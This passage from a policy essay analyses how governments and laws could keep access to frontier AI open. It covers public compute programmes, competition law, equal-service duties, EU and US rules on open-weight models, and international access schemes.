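Konwinski's comparison with the internet, which engineers kept open by building it on shared protocols, is only partly convincing. A protocol costs almost nothing to copy and users pay for their own computers, but somebody has to pay for every new frontier model before anyone can use it. He also gives no budget and no rules for admitting researchers. Access to the best closed models would depend on their owners' goodwill unless a law or a condition of public funding required it.

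### Ageing chips and the same suppliers

If a public computing cluster loses 28% of its value each year, as Cottier and colleagues assume, one bought for $500 million is worth $187 million after three years and $97 million after five. A government that buys a cluster and then waits years for the next budget will fall further behind private companies, which keep ordering new chips.

Governments can best answer this objection by buying computing time instead of machines. Under India's hourly subsidy, the owner of the chips bears most of the loss as they age, and users can move to newer ones. The gigafactories also have two phases, so that operators can add newer processors later. But an operator that expects its chips to age will include that loss in its prices, and a government that only buys time has less control than an owner. Older chips also remain useful, because better algorithms get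 more out of the same machine.

It is harder to avoid paying the companies that already dominate the market. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, points out that the chips will still be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. According to Fakti.bg, public money will cover only the AI chips, not the buildings, electricity or staff. If so, much of the €10 billion meant to make Europe more independent will go through European operators to American chipmakers.

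Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the tender describes the gigafactories as "predominantly industrial, market-driven", so their operators will have to sell most of the computing time to whoever can pay. Some of the public money may also support projects that would go ahead anyway. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that hopes to run a gigafactory near Prague, is already building the data centre and says the data centre will operate even if the bid fails.

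A publicly owned cluster, which the CalCompute law envisages, would end dependence on private cloud companies but not on Nvidia or its few competitors. Governments could reserve part of each order for new chipmakers. The gigafactory rules allow this for European start-ups, according to CDE Almería, but such companies would need years to catch up. A government can more easily attach conditions to the use of the chips. For example, it could require anyone who trains a model with a large public allocation to publish the weights, which would give the public a lasting benefit whoever sold the hardware.

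### Who controls public compute?

A government that provides compute can also refuse it. Officials might turn down a university team that wanted to study errors in police face recognition, or favour projects that suited the president. NAIRR belongs to a federal agency, and a deputy director of its new centre says its work is specifically aligned with the White House's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI. That priority may be sensible, but it shows how easily a government can steer the work.

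The programmes are currently too small to give any government much power over AI as a whole. A researcher whom NAIRR turns down can still rent chips, if they have the money. The danger would grow if public compute became large enough that most independent researchers relied on it.

Splitting control would help. The CalCompute law divides appointments to its consortium between the state's executive and the two houses of its legislature, and the gigafactories will have several operators and 18 participating governments. A programme could also let independent scientists judge applications, publish the reasons for refusals and allow appeals. These safeguards slow decisions and make it harder to concentrate the money in a few strong teams, because every government and institution involved will want a share.

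Public compute could also help people check companies and the state. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended that CalCompute give independent researchers enough computing power to test advanced AI systems and their safeguards. It suggested funding CalCompute through a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to independent verification organisations. CalCompute would then not have to compete for money in every annual budget, but its income would fall if developers paid for less verification. The researchers would also need access to the AI systems, which a computing grant would not provide.

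## Which laws could stop the owners of frontier AI from shutting others out?

A law might make a company open its models to outsiders, which a computing grant cannot do. The table lists four legal tools and the rungs of the ladder of access that each mainly protects.

| Tool | What it does | Rungs it mainly protects | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Stops powerful firms from excluding rivals, and blocks harmful mergers | Renting compute and training a new model | Most countries |
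| Equal-service duties | Make a supplier serve all customers on the same terms | Using and adapting a model through an API | Railways, power grids and telephone networks, but not AI models in general |
| Rules on open weights | Decide who may publish or use downloadable models, and with what duties | Holding the weights | The EU AI Act; bills in the US Congress |
| International access agreements | Give countries without frontier developers service, compute or money | API access and compute, sometimes a say in governance | Mostly proposals |

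### Competition law

Competition law lets an authority block a merger, strike down agreements between competitors, and punish a dominant company for keeping others out, but it does not forbid a company to be large. In AI, the same few firms make or buy the chips, rent out cloud computing, own shares in model developers, and control the phones and office software through which many people use a model. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that several competing models may all run on one company's cloud, so customers can choose among many products that all depend on the same supplier.

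In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It worried that such firms could withhold essential inputs from challengers or steer existing customers towards their own AI. In January 2025 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on the contracts that tied Microsoft to OpenAI, and Amazon and Google to Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, and some investors gained access to confidential information or exclusive rights. A cloud company that knows a developer's plans and supplies its chips can hinder the developer without buying it.

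Authorities and courts have been cautious about breaking such links. In March 2025 the UK authority decided that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. In September 2025 an American judge let Google keep its Chrome browser, despite an earlier ruling that it had illegally monopolised search. But he banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google's search engine and its Gemini app, so phone makers can install rival assistants. A year later another federal judge rejected a breakup of Google's advertising technology business (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

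The US government brought the advertising case in January 2023, before GPT-4 came out. A remedy that takes more than three and a half years could arrive long after the excluded developer has gone out of business. Interim orders are the best answer to this delay. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept competing AI chatbots off WhatsApp, before finishing its investigation. Such orders are easier to justify when they preserve access that rivals already had than when they create new access.

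Competition law can also hinder people who want to bargain together with AI companies. If thousands of journalists agreed on a common price for training on their articles, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) ask authorities to create a safe harbour, a legal guarantee that such bargaining is allowed. They doubt that open models can spread power by themselves, because profiting from one still takes capital. Their plan would send more of AI's income to the people whose work it uses, but it might make entry harder, because Google could afford a billion-dollar licence for training text while a university team could not.

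### Do three companies have 88% of the market?

A competition case usually starts with market shares, and the data on these are poor for AI. One widely repeated figure is that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 88% of American businesses' use of language models through APIs. The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) cites it as evidence of dangerous concentration and credits it to Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic and gains if Anthropic looks like a market leader. An employee of Reflection wrote the article. Reflection signed the July letter defending open weights and gains if customers worry about depending on the market leaders.

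If the figure is right, the market is very concentrated. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure, adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Three equal shares that total 88% give

3 × (88/3)² ≈ 2,580

and unequal shares give more. American authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Other data look quite different. According to a congressional report summarised in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. On Vercel, another service that passes on requests, open models had a 54% share on 25 August, according to *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

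Part of the difference may come from counting money in one case and tokens in the other. If open models handle a share t of all tokens and cost r times as much per token as closed ones, their share of spending is

(t × r) / (t × r + 1 − t)

If open models handled 60% of the tokens at a tenth of the price of closed ones, they would receive 13% of the money and closed models 87%, so both sets of figures could be roughly right. They also cover different customers, since companies that use OpenRouter have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Menlo's estimate is also from 2025, before Kimi K3. Neither set includes models that companies run on their own machines, which is why the congressional report warns that router data could drastically understate the use of Chinese models.

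A competition authority could settle the matter by demanding the contracts. Until one does, the 88% figure is a fair indication that a few suppliers earn most of the money from business customers, but it is weak evidence that those customers have no alternative suppliers.

### A duty to serve everyone on equal terms

Nineteenth-century railways could ruin a farmer by charging a neighbour less to carry the same grain, and the United States began to outlaw such discrimination in 1887. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed similar rules for AI in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The rules would require important suppliers of chips, cloud services or models to treat customers equally, and in some cases would bar a company from operating in two layers of the AI supply chain, so that it could not favour its own business over rivals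 that buy from it.

A model's owner is most tempted to shut others out when it also competes with its customers. Suppose a company charges the maker of a legal research app $18 per user a month for a model that costs $10 to run. Selling such an app costs any company another $5 per user for support and marketing, so the app maker must charge at least $23 to break even. The company then launches its own legal app at $20. It spends $15 on each user and makes $5, while the app maker loses $3 if it matches that price. A more efficient app maker, with other costs of only $3, would still lose $1.

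A regulator can detect this squeeze with a simple test:

retail price − wholesale price ≥ other costs of the app

Here $20 − $18 is $2, well below $5. To pass, the company would have to cut the price of its model to $15, raise the price of its app to $23, or combine the two. European law treats such a squeeze by a dominant firm as an abuse. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim against a telephone company in 2009, reasoning that a firm need not leave its rivals a profit if it has no duty to supply them. An American app maker would therefore probably need a new statute to challenge such a squeeze.

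The company could also charge everyone the same and give its own app better answers. Anthropic had a similar policy, which it reversed in 2026, of silently worsening Claude's answers for suspected competitors. Even if a supplier has a right to refuse a competitor, charging that competitor for a secretly worse product is hard to defend. The customer would struggle to prove that its service was worse. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in a model's success rate from 80% to 75%, it would need to run about 1,100 test tasks on its own account and another 1,100 on an account the supplier did not suspect. An equal-service law would therefore need inspectors who can examine the supplier's systems, or at least a rule that suppliers tell customers when they limit a service.

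OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, a coding tool made by Anysphere, and proposed 12 November as the date. The announcement came after SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought Cursor. OpenAI therefore competed with Cursor's owner in both AI models and coding tools. Anthropic had done something similar in 2025, when it sharply reduced the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf.

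A railway could not refuse to carry a farmer's grain just because a rival railway had bought the farm. But a rival railway learns little by sending grain, whereas a rival AI developer could train its own model on the answers it buys, which is called distillation. A sensible duty would let OpenAI forbid distillation and cut off customers that broke the rule, but not drop a customer merely because of who owns it. According to Uren, Cursor's developer, Anysphere, had also already built its own coding model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. That made Cursor less vulnerable than many customers of closed models would be, since not all of them have the engineers to do the same.

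The main objection to such duties is that they discourage investment, since a company has less reason to build something expensive if it must share it with rivals. Vincent and colleagues cite *Verizon v. Trinko*, a 2004 opinion in which the Supreme Court made this argument about telephone networks. The objection is serious in an industry with such high upfront costs. The best reply is to confine the duty to suppliers that customers cannot easily replace. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* offers a usable test. It finds private power most dangerous when a service is important to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. A small developer with many competitors would not meet these conditions, so it would remain free to choose its customers.

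A duty of equal service would also have to let companies refuse criminals, and a company could disguise a commercial refusal as a safety measure. Requiring written reasons and a quick appeal would make that harder. But the duty would cover only what a company sells, so it would not help anyone who needed a model that the developer kept for its own staff.

Two governments can also impose conflicting legal duties on the same company. China approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020 on the condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling them its best chips. In September 2025 China's regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law in connection with the deal.

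Congress has considered a narrow duty to serve. The draft *Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) includes a section on supporting maintainers of critical open-source software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that AI firms would have to give these developers access to advanced models that can find and fix vulnerabilities. The duty would cover volunteers who lack the contacts to join a trusted-partner list.

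Laws that help customers leave a provider can achieve some of what a duty to serve would. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch providers. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that he wants interoperability rules to stop AI companies from locking in customers as AI agents become part of daily work.

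### What the EU AI Act does for open weights

The EU AI Act excuses developers of open models from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. Licences that ban commercial use do not qualify, nor do licences like Meta's for Llama, which requires the largest companies to ask permission. Developers who qualify must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

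These exemptions end when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, test it against attacks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, it would reach the threshold after

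10²⁵ / (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

The much smaller Apertus trained on 15 trillion, so K3 has probably crossed the line.

Compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Kimi K2.5 scored close to GPT-5, but Epoch AI estimates that it falls below the threshold. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models will fall below it too. The European Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, but the developer may have published the weights by then. The law is fairly lenient for people who adapt models. Under the Commission's guidelines, they generally take on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The hospital laboratory could fine-tune a model on doctors' shorthand with far less than that.

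### Should the United States ban Chinese models?

The American debate has been about who made the weights. A Senate bill of January 2025 would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China. After Moonshot launched K3 in July 2026, the White House and Congress considered several proposals to ban or severely limit open-weight models, according to Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI*. In April, House Republicans had proposed a more targeted bill to sanction Chinese firms that improperly copy American models, according to Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026).

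The case for a ban is that American firms may come to depend on models made under a rival government's influence. The House committees on homeland security and on China examined that dependence in their November report. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility, and American models could cost up to 30 times more per token. The committees warned of growing security risks and a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. Uren calls their account of the specific risks "a bit handwavy", because they warn of problems that ordinary tests might not detect, and any model could have such problems. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything the model produces as untrusted and checks the files for tampering.

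A ban would stop law-abiding companies from using models they can already download and run without Beijing's involvement, while criminals would keep their copies. The companies would be pushed back to a few closed American suppliers. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues that bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them with American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices. The Atlantic Council prefers better American models, both open and closed, and security standards shared with allies. A narrower restriction, such as one covering weapons systems or power stations, is much easier to defend than a general ban.

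The Open-Source AI Leadership Act takes a milder approach. Its sponsor lists the provisions in *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The Commerce Department would identify barriers to using American open models and work with companies and start-ups to remove them. It would also publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, censorship, safeguards and help with weapons, and comparing the models' cost and performance with those of American ones.

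The bill defines a qualified open model as one that "U.S. persons" develop and make available, and excludes models from covered nations or entities they control. Switzerland's Apertus would therefore get no support, although nobody considers Switzerland an adversary. It is less clear how the department would treat an American model built on Chinese weights, such as Anysphere's, if the company published it. Global Times accuses the bill of double standards for promoting American models while publicising the risks of foreign ones. The criticism is partly fair, and the department could answer it by testing American and foreign models in the same way.

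A House subcommittee approved the bill on 1 September 2026. It still needed approval from the full committee and both houses, then the president's signature, and it will lapse if the outgoing Congress does not pass it before January. Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

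Even if the bill passed, no provision in its sponsor's summary would fund a model or require anyone to publish one. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) calls on the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That would take money or an exchange of favours with the companies that have the best models.

### Countries without a frontier developer

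Most countries cannot use their own laws to make a foreign company train a model for them or keep supplying one. They could instead negotiate a guaranteed service, a share of computing power or a share of revenue.

Nuclear fuel provides a precedent for guaranteed service. Since 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a country can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons. An AI version would be an international body with its own chips and the weights of a strong model that would serve countries whose supplier had cut them off. American companies would be very unlikely to hand over their newest weights, but the body could run an open-weight model without their permission. If such a service had existed, the countries that suddenly lost Fable 5 in June could have used K3, a weaker model, a few weeks later.

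Shared compute needs more money. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a global fund for AI with a target of $3 billion. At $3 per chip-hour, that would buy a billion chip-hours, which Colossus could supply in about seven months. The fund would be large for African universities, though small compared with what the largest technology companies invest. The location of the chips matters as much as their number, because a cluster in Nairobi owned by an African institution would be harder to switch off than credits for a data centre in Virginia.

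Revenue sharing also has a precedent in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. After five years of production, a country that extracts oil or minerals from its continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles offshore must begin paying a percentage, which other countries share. The rate starts at 1% and rises to 7%. A 1% levy on Anthropic's revenue, at its rate in spring 2026, would raise $460 million a year, or about 12 cents each for four billion people. A levy on the whole industry would raise more, but the money would not give a country access to a model if the only sellers refused to serve it.

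Enforcement would be difficult. A contract with OpenAI would not bind the American government, which could issue another directive like the one in June, and the United States has never ratified the Law of the Sea convention. Poorer countries also have little to threaten with. The EU can make rules for a market of 450 million people, although companies have sometimes responded by delaying releases there. Smaller countries would do better to negotiate together and ask for things that are hard to take back, such as model weights and chips on their own territory.

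### When safety rules protect the leaders

Safety rules can make all this harder by raising the cost of entry. Suppose that tests, audits and lawyers cost a developer $20 million a year, whatever its size. That would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $46 billion and 40% for one that earns $50 million. As with training, the cost per customer falls as a company grows.

Lawmakers try to prevent this with size thresholds. The Great American AI Act draft applies its strictest duties to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). They would have to publish safety plans, disclose risk assessments before each release and hire independent auditors every six months. The company earning $50 million would be exempt, but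 so would a start-up that had billions from investors and no sales, even if it trained a dangerous model. California's 2025 law deals with that case by placing lighter duties on everyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and adding heavier ones for those with more than $500 million in revenue.

Fixed penalties can also favour large companies. The draft allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. That is 73% of revenue for a company just over the threshold and 0.8% of Anthropic's. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would treat the two more evenly.

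Critics suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it burdens others. Economists call it regulatory capture when a law or agency comes to serve the industry it was meant to restrain. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the leading companies' calls to slow development had "very suspicious timing", since cheaper Chinese models were undercutting those companies. Von Thun warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel".

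Von Thun believes many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", and Loke sees both real worry and commercial anxiety. The danger was real, since OpenAI had just lost control of its own models. In the same article, Catherine Flick of the University of Staffordshire, who has no closed model to sell, says that removing the refusals from open models does more harm than good.

Companies can also capture a government by persuading it not to regulate. In 2025 a House committee proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee's Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs* called the result a "democracy-free decade". The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The 2026 draft would freeze state laws on how developers build AI for three years, in exchange for the federal audits. The Washington Examiner's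 *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the draft, later introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill. By December, Trahan was reworking it to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses from January, so she may not need Obernolte's support to advance it in the House.

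Every side has commercial motives, so a rule is better judged by whom it burdens and who applies it. Audits that fall only on the largest developers cost Anthropic and OpenAI money and spare newcomers. A ban on Chinese model weights, or a secret list of approved users, burdens newcomers instead.

Frontier AI companies want Congress to grant an antitrust exemption that would let them cooperate against security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. This could improve security, but it would make collusion easier. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that any company using the exemption be required to publish capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule, once they pass independent risk evaluations. Outside companies could then host the models and compete on price. The institute admits that few models may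 be suitable, because they must be good enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and not so good that they reveal the companies' secrets. A company could also meet the schedule by publishing a model nobody wants, unless the law required each release to be compared with the best model the company sells.
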